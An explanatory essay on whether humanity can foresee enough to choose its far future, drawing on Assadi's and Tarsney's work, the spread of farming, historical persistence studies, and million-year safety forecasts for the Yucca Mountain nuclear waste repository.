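# Can anyone foresee enough to choose the far future?

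## The claim that nobody can see far enough to choose

Choosing the far future means deliberately setting the course the world will follow for thousands or millions of years. Philosophers debate whether anyone ought to try, and part of that debate is about whether anyone could. One obstacle is competition among states, firms and peoples, which can push the world in directions that none of them chose. The other is that nobody knows much about what an action taken today will lead to after a few centuries, let alone a million years.

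In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi, then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examined the problem of competition and set aside the problem of ignorance. He concedes in a footnote that better coordination would not be enough, because humanity would also need to learn much more about the long-run consequences of its possible actions. He thinks it very doubtful that such knowledge is possible or likely, but he leaves the question open and cites Jeffrey Friedman's *Power without Knowledge* (2019), a critique of technocracy, as a starting point for a sceptical case. He was blunter in an interview about the paper, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. He said there is an "epistemic obstacle" to choosing, because anyone acting today would have to understand what the act "will mean millions of years from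 now". He thought that nobody can do this at present and perhaps nobody ever will, but he called the issue out of scope.

The remark contains a claim about what choosing requires and a claim about what people can know, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. In the footnote, choosing requires a great deal of knowledge, but the standard in the interview is far more demanding, since it requires understanding what an action means millions of years on.

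### Competition, and what could stop it

Assadi worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Such a future isn't bad by definition. The term also doesn't cover all competition, since firms may compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules that somebody set deliberately. A compromise that leaves everyone a little unhappy still counts as chosen if it is among the deals that the dominant actors might have struck.

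Assadi judges the resulting world from the position of the people who lived before competition shaped it, and he doesn't count the approval of whoever lives in it afterward. He does this with good reason. Many arrangements run better when the people in them approve, so competition will tend to produce inhabitants who think things are fine as they are.

Luck doesn't count as choosing either. Assadi says that if farming had turned out to be a better life than foraging, people would have ended up with something worth choosing, even though nobody had chosen the change. He is interested in whether anyone had a real opportunity to choose. That depends on knowledge, because an actor who can't tell where the options lead may pick one of them but has hardly chosen the future that follows.

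Three conditions could, in principle, keep competition from deciding the far future. A world government could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but have long-run effects that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a single ruler. Assadi borrows an example from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, since a fisher soon notices a stranger in his spot. The third condition is a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its rivals and live as it likes. The Andaman islanders may have kept their way of life for so long because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

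If none of the three holds, Assadi can't see how the world could escape an evolutionary future. If one of them does hold, the world may get an evolutionary future anyway. A world government might not use its power, or might not last: one that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth will still support life. So the chance that all three conditions fail is a lower bound:

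P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C)

Here E is an evolutionary future, G a world government, C strong multilateral coordination and D a strong defensive advantage, and the upright bar means "given". Assadi deliberately puts no numbers into the formula, so these are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 chance of no world government, a 0.7 chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 0.8 chance of no strong defensive advantage if both of the others are missing. Then

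0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336,

and some condition holds with probability 0.664. These figures take it for granted that humanity is still around and in charge. To correct for that, Assadi multiplies by the chance that neither extinction nor a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI systems comes first. If that chance is 0.9, the lower bound drops to about 0.30. His conclusion is modest, and it seems right: to dismiss an evolutionary future, one has to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Someone who thinks each condition as likely as not, when its turn comes, still gets 0.125.

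### Adding ignorance to the sum

This arithmetic leaves out knowledge. Suppose that if one of the conditions holds, there is a 0.2 chance that the people in a position to choose also know enough to do it. The probability of a chosen future is then at most 0.664 × 0.2, or about 0.13. It could be lower because people with both the knowledge and the opportunity may still fail to choose, through quarrelling or neglect. The 0.2 is invented, like the other numbers, but on these figures competition removes a third of the probability and ignorance removes four fifths of what remains.

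In the remaining 0.53, something holds competition in check but nobody knows where the options lead. A world like that has not chosen its future. By Assadi's definition its future isn't evolutionary either, because competition didn't cause it. For example, a world government could ban a technology because of a mistaken forecast, with no rival forcing it to, and its subjects could live with the result for a hundred thousand years. Assadi has no name for this case, which is reasonable in a paper about competition, but a reader who takes "not evolutionary" to mean "chosen" will be far too hopeful.

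Foresight and coordination can combine in four ways. The table groups a strong defensive advantage with coordination because such an advantage makes coordination unnecessary. Both rows use the invented value of 0.2.

| | Enough foresight | Too little foresight |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition in check** | People can choose the future, if they manage to agree on one (0.13) | People act together without knowing what they are bringing about; the future is neither chosen nor evolutionary (0.53) |
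| **Competition unchecked** | Rivals see where they are heading and go there anyway (0.07) | Rivals drift to a place that nobody saw coming (0.27) |

The tragedy of the commons is a familiar case of foresight without coordination. A hundred herders share a field. One of them doubles his grazing from 1 per cent of the grass to 2 per cent, keeps the whole benefit, and shares the loss with the other ninety-nine. The herders lose the grass even if all hundred know what will happen if everybody does this.

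The 0.2 probably shouldn't be the same in both rows, because knowledge helps people to coordinate. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the governments in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg had expected a total war rather than a limited one like the Crimean War. He also thinks that many political disputes are really about facts, such as how a tax will affect employment, and would shrink if the facts were better known. But two countries may agree that the stronger one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and still fail to settle, because nothing stops the stronger one from making new demands once its gains have made it stronger. Still, a world that has solved its coordination problems is more likely than other worlds to know a lot, so anyone who starts with a general guess about future knowledge should raise it somewhat for the top row.

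In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney separates two objections to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future. One is that people lack the power to improve the far future, and the other is that they don't know which actions would improve it. Tarsney thinks someone with enough knowledge would need almost nothing else. He imagines a person with ordinary human powers who knows the objective chances of every outcome of every possible action. This person could write a book of instructions for key people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and surprising, accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. Tarsney concludes that if longtermism fails for the rest of us, it fails because of our ignorance.

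The thought experiment is persuasive about near-omniscience, but less so about the kind of knowledge people might actually come to have. A partial answer could easily convince readers of where they are all heading without making them any better able to trust each other.

### Three things that "foresight" can mean

Some forecasts about the very far future are easy. In a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) predicts with confidence that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 and fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ stars. This forecast of a state of the world is useless for decisions because nobody can affect the number of stars, which is also roughly why the number is easy to predict.

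To make a decision, we need to forecast how the world will differ if we do one thing rather than another. These forecasts can be easy too. Tarsney gives the example of pointing a laser at the night sky. A billion years from now, some photons will be travelling through a distant region of space that would not have been there if he had pointed it elsewhere. He can even say how their wavelength would have differed if he had used the green pointer instead of the red one. In the later version of the paper, someone buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. They can be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not have been there otherwise.

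The photons don't matter to anyone, though. People want to foresee whether the difference will be good, and there are no easy examples of that. Tarsney calls this kind of forecast an evaluative practical prediction.

A little notation makes the distinction exact. Let S be some state of the world, let Sₜ mean that the world is in that state at time t, and let O₁ and O₂ be two things a person could do. The difference that the choice makes to S at that time is

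Pr(Sₜ | O₁) − Pr(Sₜ | O₂).

For the number of stars, both probabilities are close to 1, so the difference is close to 0. For the photons, one probability is close to 1 and the other is close to 0, so the difference is almost as large as it can be, but S doesn't matter. A forecast is useful only if the difference is clearly not zero and the state clearly matters.

Tarsney himself suggests that someone might correctly foresee that an action will help civilisation survive, yet have no idea whether its survival will be good. This could happen if large civilisations tend to last once they exist, while their good and bad qualities come and go. He doubts that the good and the bad would cancel almost exactly, as they would have to for the expected benefit to fall to nothing, but he thinks the worry deserves investigation.

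Assadi's phrase about what an action now "will mean" is loose enough to cover all three kinds of foresight. The sceptical case looks strongest if it concerns differences that matter. The philosopher G. E. Moore put it that way in 1903, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, arguing that our causal knowledge can't tell us how the effects of two actions will differ, except over a comparatively short time. In his talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney asked his audience what an intelligent and well-educated person of the sixteenth century might have predicted about 2019. Such a person could have predicted the tides correctly, but it is much harder to think of anything they could have done to improve 2019 while knowing that it would.

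### Acting on odds

Nobody needs certainty to act, so it would be unfair to read the demand for foresight as a demand for certainty. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a charity can spend a sum of money in one of two ways. It can treat a disease and save 300 lives for certain, which has an expected value of 300 lives. Or it can pay for monitoring that will probably achieve nothing, but that has, by the charity's credence, a 0.01 chance of stopping an epidemic that would kill 50,000 people. The expected value of the monitoring is

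0.01 × 50,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 500 lives.

By this standard the charity should pay for the monitoring, although it will most likely never save anyone. But if the credence ought to have been 0.001, the monitoring's expected value is 50 lives and the treatment is much better. So a charity that uses expected value still needs knowledge to set its credences. Tarsney asks for the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, given that person's limited ability to reason from it, rather than whatever the person happens to feel. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for cases where the evidence supports no view about which of two actions has the better consequences overall.

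Read in this way, the epistemic obstacle is lower than Assadi made it sound. An agent needs only good evidence that some important and lasting state of the world is more likely after one action than after another, not an understanding of what the action will mean in a million years. But making a good bet on the far future is different from choosing it. Tarsney's paper uses the example of a $1 million grant that raises the probability of humanity surviving the next thousand years by, on his deliberately low estimate, two parts in a hundred trillion. Such a grant might be worth making, but the person who made it would not have chosen how the world turns out. Tarsney could therefore be right that the problem of prediction is serious but not fatal to longtermism, even if Assadi's obstacle to choosing the far future remains.

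### Two ways to resist the claim

One reply is that people can foresee some far effects, and that these may be the ones that matter. A forecaster can predict that a certain condition will last once it begins without predicting the whole of history. Extinction is the obvious example, and institutions are a more doubtful one. John Adams wrote in 1787 that the institutions then being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. Assadi quotes the remark and calls it prophetic, but less than two and a half centuries have passed, so that judgment seems premature. Even if the institutions do last that long, Adams would also have needed to know how they would affect people's lives in the year 4000, compared with whatever America might have built instead.

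The other reply is that choosing does not require foreseeing. A ship's crew can reach a port by steering, without forecasting every wave, and perhaps a civilisation could do the same. Assadi's own paper lends this some support. He describes a civilisation in which AI systems do most of the work, make the important decisions and enforce the laws, and in which their goals never change. If some group of humans decided at one point what those goals would be, he says, that would count as humanity choosing its future. His description does not require the group to know what any particular action will lead to millions of years later, so his example of choosing seems not to meet the standard he set in the interview. The group would still have to know which goals to set, and that those goals would remain good in circumstances none of them had imagined.

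## The turn to farming: a change nobody chose or foresaw

Until about twelve thousand years ago, people everywhere lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Hardly anyone does now. Assadi attributes the change to competition. He argues that farming yields more food from a piece of land than foraging does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everybody farmed. Yet the early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers (Assadi cites the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen, 1995, and Patricia Lambert, 2009). Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose this path for humanity.

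He treats this account as tentative. In his interview with Hear This Idea, he pointed out that we have no memoirs from people who took up farming against their wishes. The evidence supports some steps of his account much better than others.

### More food from the land, less from an hour's work

Samuel Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested the common assumption that foragers took up farming because it was an easier way to get food. He compared the calories that recent foragers got for an hour of work with those of farmers who used hand tools and mostly had plenty of land. His figures allow for the work of husking and grinding, the grain set aside for seed, and the tenth or so of the crop that spoils in storage. Cereal farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour on average, and foraging yielded 1,662. At those rates, a household that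 needed 10,000 kilocalories a day would have worked about six hours by foraging and more than nine and a half by farming. Farmers also wait months for a harvest and depend on a few crops that can all fail in the same year. When Bowles allowed for the delay and the risk, farming's yield fell from 63 per cent of foraging's to 58 per cent.

Nobody can measure Stone Age farmers directly, and recent ones have metal tools and better crops. In wild einkorn, an early wheat, 46 per cent of the harvest is edible, against 76 per cent in the domesticated plant. Such differences make early farming look more productive than it was, so correcting for them would strengthen Bowles's result. Recent farmers' scarce land could make early farming look less productive, and he raised the farming figures by about 8 per cent to allow for this. He had data on only a few forager economies, and their returns varied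 widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But it would have to be very wrong for farming to have had the higher return.

Bowles sees little doubt that cultivation produced more food from each piece of land, and Assadi's argument depends on this. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis*, however, proposes that farmers were no better than foragers at getting energy from a territory, and that growing populations pushed both into larger settlements and more intensive harvesting.

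Foragers could gain by starting to farm even if an hour of farming brought in much less food than the average hour of foraging, because some hours of foraging bring in less than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone forages for four hours a day. The first hour goes to the best wild food and brings in 2,600 kilocalories, and the next three bring in 1,900, 1,300 and 700, for an average of 1,625. A garden that returns 1,000 an hour falls well short of that average but beats the fourth hour, so the forager gains 300 kilocalories by spending that hour in the garden. Moving the third hour there too would lose 300.

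So it could make sense to farm a little and never go further, as many peoples did for a very long time. To explain why farming took over, Bowles looks at competition between groups rather than the choices of families. In a few places, where the soil was good or wild food was scarce, farming for a living was probably worthwhile. Farmers moved about less, which made children easier to raise, so their numbers grew. They also owned grain and animals worth stealing, which may have led them to invest more in weapons. Farming could spread this way without making anyone's work lighter.

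Ancient DNA supports the claim that farmers displaced foragers, at least in Europe. The review *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago. The farmer's genome is closer to those of southern Europeans than to those of present-day northern Europeans or of three hunter-gatherers who lived in Sweden at the same time. If local foragers had simply copied a neighbour's methods, the farmer's genome should have resembled the hunter-gatherers', so migrants evidently brought farming north. Genomes don't show how often the newcomers fought for the land. The two populations also had children together, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports signs of this mixing through the Neolithic, the period in which farming began.

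### Shorter people, and more of them

Hunger and infection in childhood stunt growth, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough record of health. Research in the 1980s linked the arrival of farming with shorter adults and more bone disease. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later studies have mostly confirmed this, although in some places height stayed the same or rose a little. The usual explanation is that early farmers ate a narrower diet, faced more famines, and caught more infections in settled villages.

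Height also runs in families, so if the farmers came from somewhere else, they may have been short because their ancestors were. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2021), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They assembled 160 European skeletons, between 38,000 and 2,400 years old, for which they had both DNA and an estimate of height, usually from the long bones. They predicted each person's height from the DNA and compared it with the estimate from the skeleton. Relative to the earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic were 4.47 cm shorter than expected. People of the Bronze Age had regained 3.33 cm of that. The title of the peer-reviewed version, published in 2022, still refers to "relatively reduced health for early European farmers".

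The comparison covered 24 foragers and 39 Neolithic people. The genetic scores accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in height, so adjusting for them can't have removed all the inherited differences. When the team also controlled for ancestry, the gap shrank to 3.48 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large with a probability of 0.056. The Iberian study found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Some older studies of skeletons alone had put the loss of height at about 10 cm, but part of that loss was probably due to ancestry.

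In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They describe impaired growth followed by gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or some 240 generations.

Poor growth in childhood is bad, but it is only part of a life, so it isn't enough to support Diamond's verdict. The same bones also allow a less gloomy reading. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds smaller bodies among early farmers together with a growing population, and suggests that women's bodies put energy into more frequent births at the expense of growth. Bowles, writing in New Scientist (2011), adds that farmers may have been sickly because they lived close to one another and to their animals. If so, their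 poor health would not show that farming was a worse way to get food.

The verdict on farming also depends on when one judges it. After three thousand years there were more people, many of them shorter and sicker than their forager ancestors, whereas now, after twelve thousand, there are eight billion people, with antibiotics and books. People who know how farming turned out still dispute whether it was good, so it is hard to believe that anyone could have settled the matter in advance. Assadi's argument can still hold, because it needs only the weaker claim that most foragers of the time would not have chosen the result. That claim is plausible. *Spread of the cycles* notes that some farming groups did go back to foraging, though we can only guess how many others would have done so if there had been room.

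### What an early cultivator could have known

People were harvesting wild cereals in western Syria 14,000 years ago, sometimes with sickles, according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*. They had no particular reason to think this would lead to farming. At Chogha Golan, an early settlement in what is now Iran, people may have sown wild barley on tilled ground, yet *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* reports that other wild grasses left far more grains there than the wild cereals did. Preece, Clamp and colleagues (2017), in *Cereal progenitors differ in stand harvest characteristics from related wild grasses*, cite earlier experiments in which the ancestors of crops, grown without competition, did not consistently yield more than their wild relatives. They did find differences when they grew the plants in crowded stands, but a gatherer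 would have needed luck to predict from those differences which plants would one day feed most of humanity.

Domestication is the genetic change a plant undergoes as people repeatedly sow and harvest it. In principle a cereal can be domesticated in fewer than ten human generations, but Bowles cites evidence that rice in China took as long as five thousand years. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes a series of small steps, each of which gave people a little more control over their food. A person taking one of these steps had to foresee roughly as far as the next harvest.

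Population growth decided the outcome, but it was too slow for anyone to see. Suppose that farming made the population grow by 0.1 per cent a year, again an invented figure. A village of 200 would gain five people in 25 years, which nobody would notice among the ordinary births, deaths and departures. Over 7,000 years, the same rate would multiply a population by about 1,100.

### If they had known

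If one band of foragers had foreseen all this and refused to plant, its neighbours could still have planted, and their descendants would eventually have wanted the band's land. The band could have moved away and left the problem to its grandchildren, or it could have started planting first, knowing that farmers would prevail. So foresight might have brought farming on faster. To prevent it, foragers would have had to agree on a ban and catch anyone who broke it, for hundreds of generations, on continents whose inhabitants did not know of one another. As Assadi says, global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology.

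Nor was there a single place where someone could have stopped it. *Spread of the cycles* puts the number of independent origins of farming at six to ten or more, and The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* lists northern China, the Fertile Crescent, Mesoamerica and several parts of Africa. A little arithmetic shows what this does to the influence of any one person. Suppose there were eight regions in which farming could begin, each with a 0.5 chance of beginning it over some long period, independently of the others. The chance that it would begin somewhere is

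1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996.

Someone who prevented it for good in one region would have lowered this to

1 − 0.5⁷ = 0.992.

The difference is only 0.004, even though the act bears on one of the largest changes in human history. The real regions were not independent, because the climate changed for all of them as the last ice age ended. But a shared cause like this makes the outcome depend even less on any one person.

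An outcome can therefore be enormously important without depending on what any one person does. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, as a City Journal review explains, distinguishes an effect's significance (how much good it does), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it depended on the act). Farming has had immense effects for twelve thousand years, but hardly any individual could have determined whether it came about.

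The details may have been less inevitable. If farming had started later in the Fertile Crescent, another people might have settled Europe, with different crops, a different language and different ideas about how men and women should live. Someone who wanted to influence the distant future might have done better to try to shape customs like these, provided customs last.

### Marks that last for centuries

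In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn compared societies whose ancestors farmed with the plough and societies whose ancestors used hoes. Ploughing takes a lot of strength, so men did more of the field work than women where ploughs were used. The economists report that the descendants of plough users hold less equal views about women today and that fewer of their women have paid jobs. If they are right, a choice of tool shaped family life for many centuries, in ways the farmers who made it surely did not intend.

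The plough study belongs to a large literature on historical persistence, which links present differences between places to events in their distant past. In *Understanding Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical patterns to 25 such studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half. Neighbouring places resemble one another in income, religion, climate and much else. A hundred countries therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated cases would, and two things that vary from north to south will look connected even if neither affects the other.

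Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how badly this can mislead. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two made-up values, unrelated to each other but similar to those of nearby towns. A standard test for correlation should give a false positive about 5 per cent of the time, but it gave one in 38 per cent of their simulations. They then repeated one leading analysis from each of 30 persistence studies, correcting for broad geographical trends and for the similarity of neighbouring places. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

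The table gives three of the results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link exists, so a small p-value counts as evidence for the link.

| Study | Original method | Simple trends added | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughs and the position of women | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Jesuit missions in South America | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
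| The Spanish Inquisition | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

Conley and Kelly also replaced the real plough data with random patterns that had a similar geography. Under the original method, 30 per cent of these patterns appeared to have a significant effect.

Hans-Joachim Voth, whose own work traces Nazi violence back to medieval pogroms, defends the field. In *Persistence*, he grants that misattributed causes and selective testing are common, but he questions whether the critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. Conley and Kelly don't claim to have disproved it. They say that the past may matter as much as defenders of persistence believe, or as little as most historians suspect, and that we can't tell which from the available data. That seems the right way to read a p-value of 0.18, which is weak evidence for an effect and no evidence that the effect is zero.

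Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, reviewed seven of these papers, including the plough study, to help MacAskill decide whether to rely on them in his book. He found "moderate evidence" of long-term effects passed on from parents to children. He put the typical causal effect at 0.11 standard deviations of the outcome for each standard deviation of the historical cause. In a simple comparison, an effect of that size accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation (0.11² ≈ 0.012). Sevilla also says nobody knows whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or grow. That is the most important gap for the far future. An effect that halves every 500 years is still easy to find after 500 years, but after 10,000 years less than a millionth of it is left.

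Even if the effects are real and lasting, that would not show that people can produce the lasting effects they want. A persistence study usually starts with a difference that exists today and looks for a cause in the past, whereas someone acting for the future has to choose the cause in advance. To learn how often this works, researchers would need to examine deliberate attempts, including failed ones, with a record of what each was meant to achieve. Journals are a poor place to look for the failures. Abad and Maurer (2021) observe in *History Never Really Says Goodbye* that it is extremely hard to publish a finding that a major historical event had no effect centuries later.

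The Jesuit missions come close to a proper test, because the missionaries did set out to teach and to change how people lived. Felipe Valencia Caicedo reported that places near the old missions have more schooling and higher incomes today, but this is the result whose p-value rises to 0.51. The study of the Inquisition holds up much better. The inquisitors wanted to enforce Catholic belief, and the study reports that, centuries later, the towns where they were most active are poorer, less educated and less trusting than others.

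## Nuclear waste: safety forecasts for a million years

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Before regulators license an underground repository for it, the builders must forecast how much radiation will reach people living nearby over much of that time. In the United States, the forecast must cover a million years. Tarsney's example of someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground therefore resembles what the nuclear waste industry does, although the industry must also show that what it buries will do no harm.

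### From 10,000 years to a million

The United States planned to put its spent fuel inside Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic ash in the Nevada desert, about 160 km northwest of Las Vegas. In 1992 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a safety standard for the site and to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. An Academy committee gave that advice in the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995). EPA's general rules for such waste covered 10,000 years, and the committee found no scientific basis for stopping there. Calculations suggested that the risk might not peak for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The committee expected the local geology to stay stable for about a million years and thought scientists could assess most physical and geological aspects of a repository over that time. It advised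 EPA to apply the safety limit at the time of greatest risk, whenever that came.

EPA kept the 10,000-year period anyway. Its 2001 rule required the Energy Department, which would build the repository, to stay within the dose limits for that period only. For later years, the department only had to calculate doses up to the time of the peak and publish them in an environmental impact statement. Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the 10,000-year period and rejected the other challenges to EPA's rule. Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy's advice and EPA hadn't, so the judges didn't need to decide whether anyone can forecast doses for a million years.

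The agency then had to choose a limit for the remaining 990,000 years. An average American gets roughly 300 millirem (the American unit of radiation dose) a year from natural sources, and in 2005 EPA proposed to allow another 350 a year from the repository. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, objected that this was as much as 58 chest X-rays a year, and wanted a limit of 15 millirem for the whole period. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) set the limit at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. The Energy Department, which had applied for a licence a few months earlier, had calculated doses far below both limits.

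| Years after closure | EPA's limit (millirem a year) | Highest average dose in the 2008 application | Limit divided by dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 15 | about 0.24 | about 60 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 100 | about 2 | about 50 |

The department moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and nobody has built the repository.

Geology can't tell anyone whether the later limit should be 15 or 100. The Academy's committee had noted that 100 millirem a year is the usual ceiling for all man-made sources except medicine, and that countries typically allot 10 to 30 of it to waste disposal. EPA gave a single repository the whole allowance. The committee also put the risk under EPA's existing dose limit, which was 15 millirem, at about 5 harmful health effects in every 10,000 lifetimes. If the risk is proportional to the dose, then 100 millirem a year means

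5 × 100 ÷ 15 ≈ 33 in every 10,000 lifetimes,

or about one in 300. The committee had described a principle of fairness between generations, on which people in the future should bear no greater risk than people would accept today. The 2008 limits don't meet it. EPA pointed to the greater uncertainty of the later figures, but that is a weak reason to allow more harm, especially as an average dose already takes the bad possibilities into account.

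### How analysts make the forecast

A safety assessment begins with a list of features, events and processes that could matter. A fault in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and corrosion is a process. Analysts strike out whatever is too unlikely or too weak to affect the result. For Yucca Mountain, they could ignore an event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening within 10,000 years. A process that nobody thought to list will be missing from every later calculation.

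Next they work out how long the metal containers will last. The containers that Finland will use have a copper shell 5 centimetres thick, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). For such a shell to last a million years, it must lose on average less than

5 cm ÷ 1,000,000 years = 50 nanometres a year,

which is less than a thousandth of the width of a hair. In a ten-year laboratory test, copper corroding at that rate would lose half a thousandth of a millimetre. The engineers would then have to extend the result to a period 100,000 times as long.

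Once a container leaks, water can carry radioactive atoms away. Many of them stick to minerals for a while, so they travel more slowly than the water does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nearest well is 20 km from the repository, that groundwater moves 10 metres a year, and that plutonium moves 40 times more slowly than the water. The plutonium reaches the well after

40 × 20,000 ÷ 10 = 80,000 years.

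Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so only about a tenth of it would remain after an 80,000-year journey through the rock. If neptunium-237, with a half-life of 2.1 million years, made the same journey, 97 per cent of it would arrive. The dose may peak so late partly because most of the radioactivity decays inside the containers or in the rock, while a few very long-lived isotopes outlast the metal containers.

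To turn all this into a dose, the analysts need to know how much of the water somebody drinks and how much food it irrigates. Nobody knows the exact corrosion rate or speed of the water, so the analysts give each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, with a probability for each value. They then pick one value for each quantity at random and run the whole model, and they repeat this hundreds of times or more.

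The average of these runs can depend on very few of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst makes 1,000 runs. In 900 of them the peak dose is 0.1 millirem a year, in 90 it is 5, and in 10 it is 400. The average is

(900 × 0.1 + 90 × 5 + 10 × 400) ÷ 1,000 = 4.54 millirem a year.

The ten worst runs account for 88 per cent of the average. If the analyst had judged the worst case half as likely, the average would have been about 2.5. So the average that regulators compare with the limit may depend mostly on an analyst's judgment of how likely an event is, when that event will probably never happen.

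Nobody can run a repository for a million years to test the model, so geologists look for places where something similar has happened naturally. The best known is Oklo, in Gabon. About two billion years ago, the uranium ore there was rich enough to start a chain reaction, and it worked on and off as a nuclear reactor for hundreds of thousands of years. French scientists discovered this in 1972. The plutonium had decayed close to where it formed, and many of the other reaction products had hardly moved, although iodine and caesium had mostly escaped.

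Oklo shows that rock can hold some of the most dangerous elements for far longer than any regulator requires. It is weaker evidence about Yucca Mountain, because the fuel there would sit above the water table, in contact with air, and uranium dissolves much more easily in those conditions. Natural analogues also tend to be cases where the material stayed in place, since the French scientists would have found nothing at Oklo if the ore had dissolved and washed away.

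Critics of Yucca Mountain also disputed how much the rock would contribute. According to NIRS, the Energy Department told a review board in 1999 that the man-made waste package would provide 99.7 per cent of the containment and the mountain less than 0.1 per cent. NIRS was campaigning against the repository, so its account needs checking. If it is right, even a million years of stable geology would add little containment, and the forecast would depend on how fast an alloy corroded that engineers had known for only a few decades.

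The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects' *State of Nevada and related findings indicating that the proposed Yucca Mountain* (1998), another opponent's document, cites chlorine-36 from atmospheric bomb tests, found on the surfaces of cracks in the rock. Its presence would mean that some rainwater had seeped down in less than fifty years. Later measurements, made to settle the matter, conflicted, and this uncertainty about recent water movement weakens a forecast for the next million years.

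### The people in the forecast

The Academy's committee was much less confident about predicting society than about predicting rock. It said that projecting human behaviour over very long periods is beyond the limits of scientific analysis. Accidental drilling is the most likely way for a good repository to be breached. Whether people will drill there depends on what they want, what technology they have and what they remember, and nobody can forecast future knowledge in detail without already having it. The committee concluded that nobody can assess how often intrusions will happen in the far future. It recommended working out the consequences of an intrusion to see how well the repository would withstand it.

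EPA's rule for Yucca Mountain stipulates that someone exploring for water drills a single hole through a decayed waste package and into the groundwater. The Energy Department must calculate the resulting dose. EPA doesn't predict whether or how often this will happen. The calculation resembles a crash test, in which a car hits a wall at a fixed speed and nobody predicts how often its owner will crash.

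EPA also defined the hypothetical person who receives the dose, the "reasonably maximally exposed individual," as someone who lives as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley do today. The Academy's committee had disagreed about whom to choose. One member, Thomas Pigford, wanted the traditional subsistence farmer. According to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995), the chairman, Robert Fri, replied that the real issue was whether to assume that the farmer would drill his well where the contamination was worst, and most of the committee said no. In the preface to its report, the committee accepts that science can inform this choice but not determine it.

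A million years is more than eighty times as long as people have farmed anywhere. The dose for the year 500,000 is calculated for a person who will almost certainly not exist, living in a society unchanged since EPA wrote the rule. The figure is useful for comparing repositories, but it can't be used to predict how many people will fall ill, because by then the valley may be empty or hold a large city, or cancer may be easy to cure.

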